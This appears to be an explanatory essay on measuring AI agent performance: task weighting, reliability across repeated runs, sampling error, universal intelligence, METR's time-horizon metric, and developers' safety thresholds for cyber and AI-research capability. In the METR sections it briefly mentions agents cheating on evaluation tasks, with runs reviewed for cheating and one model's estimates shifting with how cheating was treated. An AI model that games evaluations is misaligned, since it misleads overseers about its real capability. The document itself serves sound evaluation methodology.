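An agent that knows its task can follow the best policy for each task, so its highest average is the weighted sum of the tasks' optimal values. An agent that does not know its task must act the same way on all of them until its observations differ, so its highest average may be lower. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes how to turn the second case into a single partially observable process by joining all the environments and hiding from the agent which one it is in.

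With more steps, the agent may be able to work out which task it has. The earlier example of a bug in file A or file B is a lottery over two such tasks. Fixing a file without testing works half the time, but an agent that can run three tests before choosing a file to fix succeeds with probability 0.896.

Most agent benchmarks lie between the two cases. The prompt describes the task but may omit important facts. In Li and colleagues' tasks, a simulated customer opens with a request and gives other details only if the agent asks. An agent that does not ask has to guess, as does one that submits a fix without running a test.

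### Why a guarantee can require a coin toss

An evaluator might care about a policy's lowest success probability on any of the tasks instead of the average. The lowest is what the policy guarantees if someone else picks the task. In the two-door example, an agent that doesn't know the correct door and always opens the same one succeeds with probability 1 on one task and 0 on the other, so its lowest success probability is 0. If it tosses a coin, it succeeds with probability 0.5 on both tasks. This is the best possible guarantee, and no deterministic policy achieves it.

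As with a single task, randomising between deterministic policies cannot raise the best average success probability. If the agent does not know its task, randomising can raise the best worst-case success probability, because one policy may succeed on the tasks where another fails. The theorem's result that some deterministic policy is best therefore holds for the average but not, in general, for the worst case when the task is hidden. If the agent knows its task, one deterministic policy is best on every task, so it is also best in the worst case.

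Chatterjee, Doven and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, study the hidden case for a broad class of goals that includes reaching a target. They find that when the best guarantee is below 1, achieving it generally requires randomisation. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, give an example with two possible starting states, each with its own best action. Tossing a coin between these two actions guarantees only 0.5, while tossing a coin between two other actions, neither of which is best from either state, guarantees 0.75. Brice and colleagues also prove that with *n* possible environments, the agent never needs to randomise among more than *n* deterministic policies.

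Bordais and Raskin (2026), in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics*, prove that the best guarantee equals the best average under the least favourable weights. If the left door has weight *w*, the best average for an agent that does not know the door is the larger of *w* and 1 − *w*. This average is lowest at *w* = 1/2, where it equals the guarantee of 0.5. Their proof covers tasks without a step limit. With a step limit and finitely many deterministic policies, the same result follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem for two-player games.

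### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose agent X succeeds with probability 0.9 on one task and 0.1 on another, while agent Y succeeds with probabilities 0.4 and 0.5. If the first task has weight *w*, their averages are

*A*(X) = 0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.8*w*,

*A*(Y) = 0.4*w* + 0.5(1 − *w*) = 0.5 − 0.1*w*.

The two agents have equal averages when the first task's weight, *w*, is 4/9. With equal weights, X leads by 0.50 to 0.45. With *w* = 0.4, Y leads by 0.46 to 0.42. The ranking depends on the choice of weights, so more runs would not settle which agent is better.

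If one agent does at least as well as another on every task, no choice of weights can reverse their ranking. For cases where each agent does better than the other on some task, Mifrani and Noll keep the objectives separate and look for all the efficient policies. A policy is efficient if no other policy is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

If an evaluator moves 1% of the total task weight from some tasks to others, any agent's average success changes by at most one percentage point, and the gap between two agents changes by at most two. An agent that leads by five points therefore stays ahead after any change that moves less than 2.5% of the weight. Bordais and Raskin prove the corresponding limit for the best achievable average.

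Models' performance often differs between kinds of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that no model was best in all five business areas that Li and colleagues tested. A company's best choice of model may therefore depend on how much of its work is in retail and how much in insurance.

The framework also compares the model Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on tasks of this type. Its average success rate rose in every area, by amounts ranging from 4 percentage points in retail to about 15 in banking support. But the observed success rate rose on only 291 individual tasks, while it fell on 126 and stayed the same on 90. Many of these changes were probably due to chance, since only 164 of the rises and falls were statistically significant at the 95% level. Still, a company that used the model mainly for tasks on which it got worse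 would be worse off after the upgrade, even though the average rose in every area.

### Equal averages, different agents

Consider two sets of tasks on which an agent averages 0.5. In the even set, its success probability is 0.5 on every task. In the split set, it is 1 on half of the tasks and 0 on the other half. If the agent makes ten independent tries at each task, the results are very different:

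| | Even set | Split set |
|---|---|---|
| Average success probability on one try | 50% | 50% |
| Tasks with at least one success in ten tries | 99.9% | 50% |
| Tasks with ten successes in ten tries | 0.1% | 50% |

In the split set, a user can learn which tasks the agent always completes and give it only those. In the even set, choosing tasks doesn't help, but a user who can recognise a success can almost always get one by retrying. With only one run per task, an evaluator would see about half the tasks pass in either set and could not tell the two apart.

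Results for real models are somewhere in between. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each task. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all runs and passed 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. If its success probability had been 66.5% on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them in all 20. Kimi-K3 averaged 57.4%, 9 points lower than Claude Opus 5, but passed only 17.6% of the tasks in all 20 runs, 30 points lower. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 51.7%. It passed 10.9% of the tasks in all 20 runs, 10.7% in none, and the remaining 78.4% in some.

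In one setting of *Bank-World*, the two measures rank the models differently. Over eight attempts at each of 25 tasks, the model listed as Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once, and the one listed as Opus completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts, while Gemini completed none that reliably.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, ran 12 models three times on each of 73 tasks. In 30.6% of the 876 combinations of model and task, some runs succeeded and others failed. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash had nearly the same average success rate, 58.9% and 59.4%, but Qwen passed 50.7% of the tasks in all three runs and Gemini passed 42.5%. For most models, more than half of the steps missed in failed runs were steps the same model completed in another run of the same task.

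Two runs over the same tasks can have almost identical averages and yet disagree on many individual tasks, as *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of agents that work on websites, points out. Two runs would disagree on about half of the tasks in the even set above, but on none in the split set.

### What an average implies about single tasks

An average limits how many tasks an agent can be good at, even when per-task results are unavailable. Let *a* be the average and *s* the share of tasks, by weight, on which the success probability is at least *t*.

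These tasks alone contribute at least *s* × *t* to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero. So *a* ≥ *st*, which gives

*s* ≤ *a*/*t*.

For a lower limit, suppose that the agent does as well as the definition allows. It then succeeds with probability 1 on the share *s* and with probability just under *t* on the rest. The average can't exceed *s* + (1 − *s*)*t*, which gives

*s* ≥ (*a* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

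Suppose we want to know on how many tasks an agent succeeds at least half the time, so that *t* = 0.5:

- With an average of 0.05, the share is at most 0.05/0.5 = 10%. It is exactly 10% if the agent has a success probability of 0.5 on a tenth of the tasks and 0 on the rest. The lower formula gives a negative number, so the share may also be zero.
- With an average of 0.6, the share is at least (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 20%. It comes down to 20% if the agent always succeeds on a fifth of the tasks and succeeds just under half the time on the rest. The upper formula gives 120%, so the share may also be 100%, for instance if the success probability is 0.6 on every task.

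Very different agents can have the same average success probability of 5%. One might always complete 5% of the tasks and never complete the others. Another might have a 5% chance on every task, and would then complete more than 99% of them at least once in 100 independent tries at each. A high average is also weak evidence of very high reliability, because an agent that averages 95% may not reach 99% on any task.

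Results from repeated runs give much tighter limits. Claude Opus 5's average of 66.5% does not show that it succeeds at least 90% of the time on any task. But it passed about 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs, and this share estimates the average over tasks of its success probability raised to the 20th power. On tasks with a success probability below 0.9, the 20th power is below 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12. By the same argument as before, and apart from sampling error, the model has a success probability of at least 0.9 on at least (0.475 − 0.12)/(1 − 0.12), or about 40%, of the tasks.

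### Sampling error across tasks and across runs

An observed average may differ from the true one because of luck in the runs, or because of which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose an evaluator draws *M* tasks independently from a large population and runs the agent *N* times on each. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the variance of the average as

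(τ² + *v*/*N*)/*M*,

where τ² is the variance of the success probability from task to task, and *v* is the mean of *p*(1 − *p*) over tasks. More runs reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both.

If the evaluator wants to know only how the agent does on these tasks, the τ² term drops out, and enough runs can make the error as small as desired. But even knowing the exact success probability on each of 20 tasks leaves uncertainty about tasks outside the benchmark. The table shows the standard errors if success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that τ² = 1/12 and *v* = 1/6.

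| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.091 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| 20 | Unlimited | 0 | 0.065 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.025 |

With 400 runs in total, an evaluator can estimate the population average much more precisely by running 400 tasks once each than by running 20 tasks 20 times each. But one run per task can't show how consistently the agent succeeds on the same task, so an evaluator who wants to measure consistency has to repeat tasks.

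A common mistake is to treat each run as a separate task. In the framework's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, this mistake gave a standard error of 0.025, when the correct figure was 0.073. An evaluator who used the smaller figure would report a confidence interval about a third as wide as it should be.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent draws, but benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks. If tasks come in groups of *g*, and the success probabilities of two tasks in the same group have correlation *r*, the τ² term grows by a factor of 1 + (*g* − 1)*r*. For example, MirrorCode's 30 tasks consist of 15 programs, each in two languages. If the correlation between the two versions of a program were 0.8, the factor would be 1.8, and the 30 tasks would be about as informative about performance on other programs as 17 independent tasks.

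Large groups of related tasks can increase the standard error more. The 507 tasks of Li and colleagues come from five business areas, and Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate in these areas ranged from 46% to 64%. Treating the tasks as random draws within the five areas gives the overall average a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. An evaluator who wants to predict the model's success in other business areas should treat the five areas as the sample, which raises the standard error to about 3.3 points. This figure is rough because there are only five areas.

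When two agents attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should calculate the difference in their success rates on each task and then the standard error of the mean difference. If one agent's success probability is 0.1 higher on every task, the difference between their averages is 0.1 whichever tasks the benchmark contains, although both averages may vary a lot with the choice of tasks.

None of these calculations can correct an unrepresentative set of tasks, such as one that contains only work a program can grade.

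### Universal intelligence

The boldest average in the literature covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, describe intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π).

The sum is over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. *V*<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which equals its success probability if the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

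There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Under this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very low intelligence, because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. A program that learns simple patterns in any environment scores higher. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no algorithm can compute *K* for every environment.

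The length of a program also depends on the programming language, or formally, on the universal Turing machine used. Switching languages changes every *K* by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But the weights depend exponentially on *K*, so a difference of 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 1,000.

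In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that the choice of weights can overturn any ranking. They describe an environment in which one first action leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to no reward ever. They give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all the others. An agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, and any agent that makes the wrong one scores below 0.001, however capable it is otherwise.

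Similar constructions can make the best possible agent under one weighting score close to zero under another, and can bring an agent that does nothing arbitrarily close to the top score. These weightings are artificial but hard to exclude by a general rule. For one family of them, a program of about ten bits can translate from an ordinary machine to one biased by a factor of 1,000. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

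Comparing agents environment by environment does not rank them either. For any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment leads them to the point where they diverge and then rewards only the first agent's choice, while another rewards only the second's. So no agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, which makes every agent efficient in Mifrani and Noll's sense.

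*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) suggests that the measure's dependence on the machine "could be considered a feature", because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a language in which chess environments have the shortest programs. The paper also proposes narrowing the choice of machine by allowing negative rewards and requiring each environment to be exactly as complex as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then always scores zero. Many machines still meet this condition, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) acknowledges that other inherently desirable properties are "elusive".

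The most recent defence of the measure is less ambitious than the original. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg and Hutter, use the measure in a Google DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI*, to formalise the idea of increasingly broad capability, but say they do not mean it literally. They add that it could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest. This is sensible, but someone then has to decide which tasks those are and how much each one counts, as with any benchmark.

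Other critics object to Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects weighting those environments by simplicity. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although almost all environments are more complex than that.

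These objections also apply, less strongly, to ordinary benchmarks. A weighting can only be right for a purpose, such as predicting how an agent will do on the requests that a particular company receives. Equal weights also need a justification, because they make each kind of task count in proportion to how many tasks of that kind the benchmark's designers happened to write.

### When an average is enough

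An average answers one question exactly: how many successes to expect. If a help desk gives an agent 1,000 requests a month and the agent's average on such requests is 0.6, the help desk can expect 600 successes, however unevenly they are spread over the different kinds of request. This holds if:

- the requests arrive in the proportions given by the weights;
- the agent has one try at each request;
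- the agent knows as much about each task as it did in the evaluation;
- every success is worth about the same, and every failure costs about the same. If some failures are far worse than others, the weights have to reflect this, which matters particularly for safety decisions.

The first condition fails if someone chooses tasks with the agent's strengths in mind. Agent X has an average of 0.5 with equal weights, but a person who needs only the first task gets a success probability of 0.9. The average over a set of dangerous tasks can therefore be low even if the agent is very good at the one task an attacker wants done.

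A long list of per-task results can be hard to use and does not on its own predict results on new tasks. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, estimate separate abilities instead. They studied 68 agents that had to find rewards in a 3D environment, using 69 tasks that varied in features such as the size and distance of the reward. From these features and each agent's results, they used a statistical model to estimate how well the agent could see and navigate. Agents with similar averages sometimes had very different abilities, and so would do well on different new tasks. The method relies on people identifying the right abilities and task features, which is much harder for software engineering than for finding objects in an arena.

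Alongside an average, evaluators should publish:

- the weight of each task and the reason for it, along with the weights at which the order of the leading agents would change;
- the number of runs and successes on each task, or, if the tasks must stay secret, the number of tasks with each number of successes;
- the average and the lowest success rate for each group of similar tasks;
- a standard error for these particular tasks and another for the population they represent, with the number of independent groups;
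- the facts about each task that the agent did not have at the start, and whether it could have found them out.

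## Success rate by task length: METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It estimates how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, rather than averaging over all its tasks. The time horizon is the task length at which the estimated success rate equals a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. METR chose length because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

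### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first times professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours instead of two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the version of the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, which had 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

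METR then runs the agent several times on each task, reviews suspicious runs for cheating, and records every run as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results. If *p* is the agent's success rate on tasks that take a person *t* minutes, the curve assumes that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log<sub>2</sub> *t*.

The left-hand side, the log-odds of success, is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and rises with *p*. Each doubling of the task length lowers the log-odds by β. METR chooses the α and β that make the recorded passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

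Solving for *t* gives the length at which the agent succeeds with probability *q*:

*t*<sub>*q*</sub> = 2<sup>(α − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)))/β</sup>.

Suppose the fit gives α = 3.5 and β = 0.5. For *q* = 0.5 the logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128 minutes. For *q* = 0.8 it is ln 4, about 1.39, and the 80% horizon is about 19 minutes. The whole curve falls quite slowly:

| Time a person needs | Agent's success rate |
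|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 82% |
| 32 minutes | 73% |
| 64 minutes | 62% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 256 minutes | 38% |
| 512 minutes | 27% |

### What 50% means for a single task

A 50% horizon of two hours could mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task, or that it always succeeds on half of them and always fails on the rest. METR says actual results fall between the two. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

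If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six independent runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. When a model attempted a task, all its runs had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected from METR's type of curve if runs were independent.

Someone who wants GPT-5 to do a particular two-hour job therefore learns little from the 50% figure. They would learn more by running the job a few times, provided they can check the result.

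### The constant-hazard model

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve in 2025. It assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing for good in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. This is the earlier calculation with fatal errors, with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays exponentially with length, and the 50% horizon *h* is its half-life:

*p*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>.

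Setting *p* to 0.8 gives *t*/*h* = ln 0.8/ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32. So under constant hazard, every agent's 80% horizon is about 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. From the 50% figure, a constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. For OpenAI's earlier model o3, METR's figures were 92 and 20 minutes, and the predicted 80% horizon is 30 minutes. The constant-hazard model also errs on long tasks. For tasks four times as long as GPT-5's 50% horizon, it predicts a success rate of 6%, while the logistic curve through METR's two figures gives 24%.

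So one half-life can't describe GPT-5's results on the whole suite. The hazard might still be constant within each task if some tasks are riskier than others. Suppose that, at any given length, half the tasks have a half-life of 35 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 22 hours. The average success rate is then 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 137 minutes, which matches METR's figures. At 137 minutes, the agent succeeds on about 7% of runs on the risky tasks and 93% on the safe ones. With six runs per task, about a third of all tasks of this length would show only successes, a third only failures and a third a mixture. METR found roughly this split for tasks of about this length.

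This match is weak evidence for constant hazard, because other explanations also fit. For example, an agent might lack a skill that some tasks need and fail those tasks regardless of their length. To tell these explanations apart, an evaluator would have to record when each failed run became unrecoverable. The evidence on recovery from errors suggests that the hazard is rarely constant in practice, since many agents notice and repair their mistakes.

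### Higher reliability

METR publishes no 99% horizon. If extended, the logistic curve through GPT-5's two figures predicts 99% success on tasks of about 29 seconds, while the constant-hazard curve with the same 50% horizon predicts it on tasks of about 2 minutes. METR would need many tasks that take a person seconds to tell which curve fits better, and it says such tasks are hard to design and time reliably. Broken tasks would also strongly affect the result.

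METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because the trends for those two are very similar. That may be right, but knowing the growth rate isn't enough to work out how long a task an agent can do today with a 99% success rate.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task of some length, and that half the tasks of that length are easier than the typical one by 2 units of log-odds and half are harder by 2. The agent then succeeds on 97% of attempts at the easier tasks and 35% at the harder ones, for an average of 66% rather than 80%. If the agent instead succeeds 50% of the time on the typical task, the two rates are 88% and 12%,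 which still average 50%.

The reasoning is sound for a curve that describes a typical task. But METR fits its curve to passes and failures, including those on hard tasks, so the curve should already be close to the average. Nguyen and Fithian's main model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length, and for the strongest AIs its curves nearly match the simpler ones. A tenfold error is therefore unlikely for those AIs, at least at lengths where the suite has plenty of tasks.

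### Whether longer tasks are harder for an AI

In METR's curve, every doubling of human time increases difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's public data. They replaced the straight line in log<sub>2</sub> *t* with a spline, a flexible smooth curve, and required it to rise with human time and have the same shape for every AI. They also fitted an item-response model, of the kind used for standardised exams, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

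To compare the models, they held back a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted each model to the remaining families and scored its predictions for the ones held back. Their baseline was a version of METR's method that uses the same β for every AI. This version did better than METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures, and both new models beat it on all 12. The improvement for a single AI was mostly too small to distinguish from chance, but the pooled comparison is fairly convincing.

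The new models show that a 30-minute task in METR's suite is only a little harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Letting task difficulty differ from the time humans take moved the estimates outside their confidence intervals for some AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. METR (2026) had considered this relatively unlikely in a March research note. The affected AIs are mostly from the GPT-4 era, and estimates for the newest models in the data, which run to May 2026, hardly changed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

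Their analysis also suggests that METR's chart works better as a ranking of ability than as a scale in minutes. When they rescaled and plotted the abilities from their item-response model, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons and matched them more closely than the model's own horizons did. The conversion from ability to human time is the fragile step. If difficulty again stopped rising with task length somewhere beyond 30 hours, where the suite had no tasks, a modest gain in ability could raise horizons sharply.

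Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, one can't say that a model is a big leap or that progress is speeding up. The flat stretch is a good example of the problem. It also shows that data can reveal some of the distortion, so the objection is a reason to be cautious about the shape of the trend, but not to ignore the trend.

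The time humans take on a task is a useful measure only if it predicts whether AI agents succeed, and outside software it sometimes doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time correlated only weakly with success on video-understanding tasks, and a finding by Mertens and colleagues that it predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Errors in the human times

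METR's fit treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even when it comes from a few people or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, which made the confidence intervals of the horizons 14% wider. The doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation.

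The horizons themselves are less certain. If everyone METR timed was faster or slower than typical by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. A two-hour horizon could then really be 52 minutes or 4.6 hours. METR also leaves failed human attempts out of the average time, although someone who gave up would probably have needed longer than those who finished. Taking these attempts into account raised horizons by 28–47%.

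A uniform error in the recorded task times does not change the growth rate. If every recorded time is half the true one, every horizon is also halved, and the ratio between two models' horizons stays the same.

An error that grows with task length does not cancel out. Suppose only unusually good engineers finished the longest tasks, so that a task recorded as 16 hours would take a typical professional 32. A measured rise from 1 hour to 16 is four doublings, but the true rise would be five, so the true doubling time would be a fifth shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

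### Why the old suite failed above 16 hours

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks long enough that the agent often fails them. Such tasks were scarce when METR evaluated Claude Opus 4.6, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The suite had only 19 software tasks with an estimated length of more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. Its estimated 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

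The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, which is over a year of progress at a doubling time of four months. The human times were also guesses more often for long tasks than for short ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter, called the suite nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which varied so much with the treatment of cheating, were mostly above 16 hours.

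Writing longer tasks solves only part of the problem. Cotra wonders whether time horizon is still a meaningful measure for work that takes weeks. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish because each action depends on the last, but a month-long project usually splits into parts that several people can do at once. If every long project could be split into shorter ones, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project well requires understanding the whole. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring the calendar time a large team would need instead of one person's working time.

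METR does not count work as one long task if it splits trivially into independent pieces. It treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The rule is harder to apply to a large software project, which splits only partly.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results. Newsroom America reports that METR had added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

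That is about a tenfold increase each year. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January version of the suite, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounted for a sizable share of compute spending. The November figure does not show that slowdown yet.

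The new doubling time is uncertain, however, because most human times in the new suite are estimates, and their errors may depend on task length. Horizons are growing faster than METR's figure implies if experts underestimate long projects more than short ones, and more slowly if they overestimate them more.

Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few such tasks to estimate a doubling time, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

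### Critics and uses

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR rejects this reading. The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new hire, so a professional who knows the project would often need less time. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Most jobs also involve other people and results that a program can't score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

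The dispute with Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is about the size of these differences. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. According to Faisal's summary, the horizon on this work at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Naam estimated that METR's chart would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long for the same models, or roughly 9 and 6 hours. Naam derived these longer horizons, which METR did not measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

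One objection Naam lists to this comparison is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. If a tenth of the tasks at every length were impossible, GPT-5's 80% horizon would fall from 25 to 11 minutes, but its 50% horizon only from 137 to 104. On a curve with GPT-5's slope, about 19% of the tasks would have to be impossible to shorten the 80% horizon 33-fold. That may be too many for impossible tasks to explain the whole difference, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite. Naam's comparison is good evidence that horizons on everyday work are much shorter, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

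The time horizon is most useful for tracking how AI capability on well-specified software tasks grows over several years, because the doubling time is the result least affected by changes in method. It can also show that one agent is better than another when the gap is large compared with the confidence intervals and both agents had adequate token budgets. It can't give the success probability on a particular task, and a 50% horizon measured on software tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will perform in another field.

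In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to an AI. Some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because errors have serious consequences or are hard to spot. If GPT-5's success curve is extended that far, it reaches 98% at tasks of a little over a minute. METR adds that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work automated. An agent may need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

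## Using success probabilities to judge a safety threshold

When an agent's task is a cyberattack or the design of a weapon, the worry is that it will succeed, rather than that it will fail, as with ordinary work. Developers set capability thresholds for such tasks in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on severe risks. The wording of these thresholds can have legal consequences. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

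### What the thresholds ask for

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two ways a model can reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

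An evaluator can test for both directly, because each describes something an agent either does or fails to do. But the definition doesn't specify a success probability, number of attempts or budget. A model that breaks into a hardened network once in 100 tries can in one sense do it, even though it almost always fails. Because the definition includes the word "many", the evaluator also needs results on a range of systems.

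Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. To judge this, evaluators need to compare attackers' success rates with and without the model. If a criminal group breaks into a certain kind of network in 15% of attempts with the model and 14% without it, the model has added very little. Evaluators also have to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

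Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which it revised in July 2026, depends on how fast AI capabilities are improving. Cotra (2026) summarises the conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect that capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI doing the research is the cause, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

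No success rate on research tasks can settle whether an agent would double the overall pace of progress, because several steps separate the tasks from the pace. In Cotra's rough model, capabilities depend on both computing power and better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these two matter equally, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. An agent could pass every task in a research benchmark and still fall short of this speedup, for instance if its ideas had to wait for experiments.

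Success rates are used to measure progress. According to Cotra, METR found that capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the twelve months before. The measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

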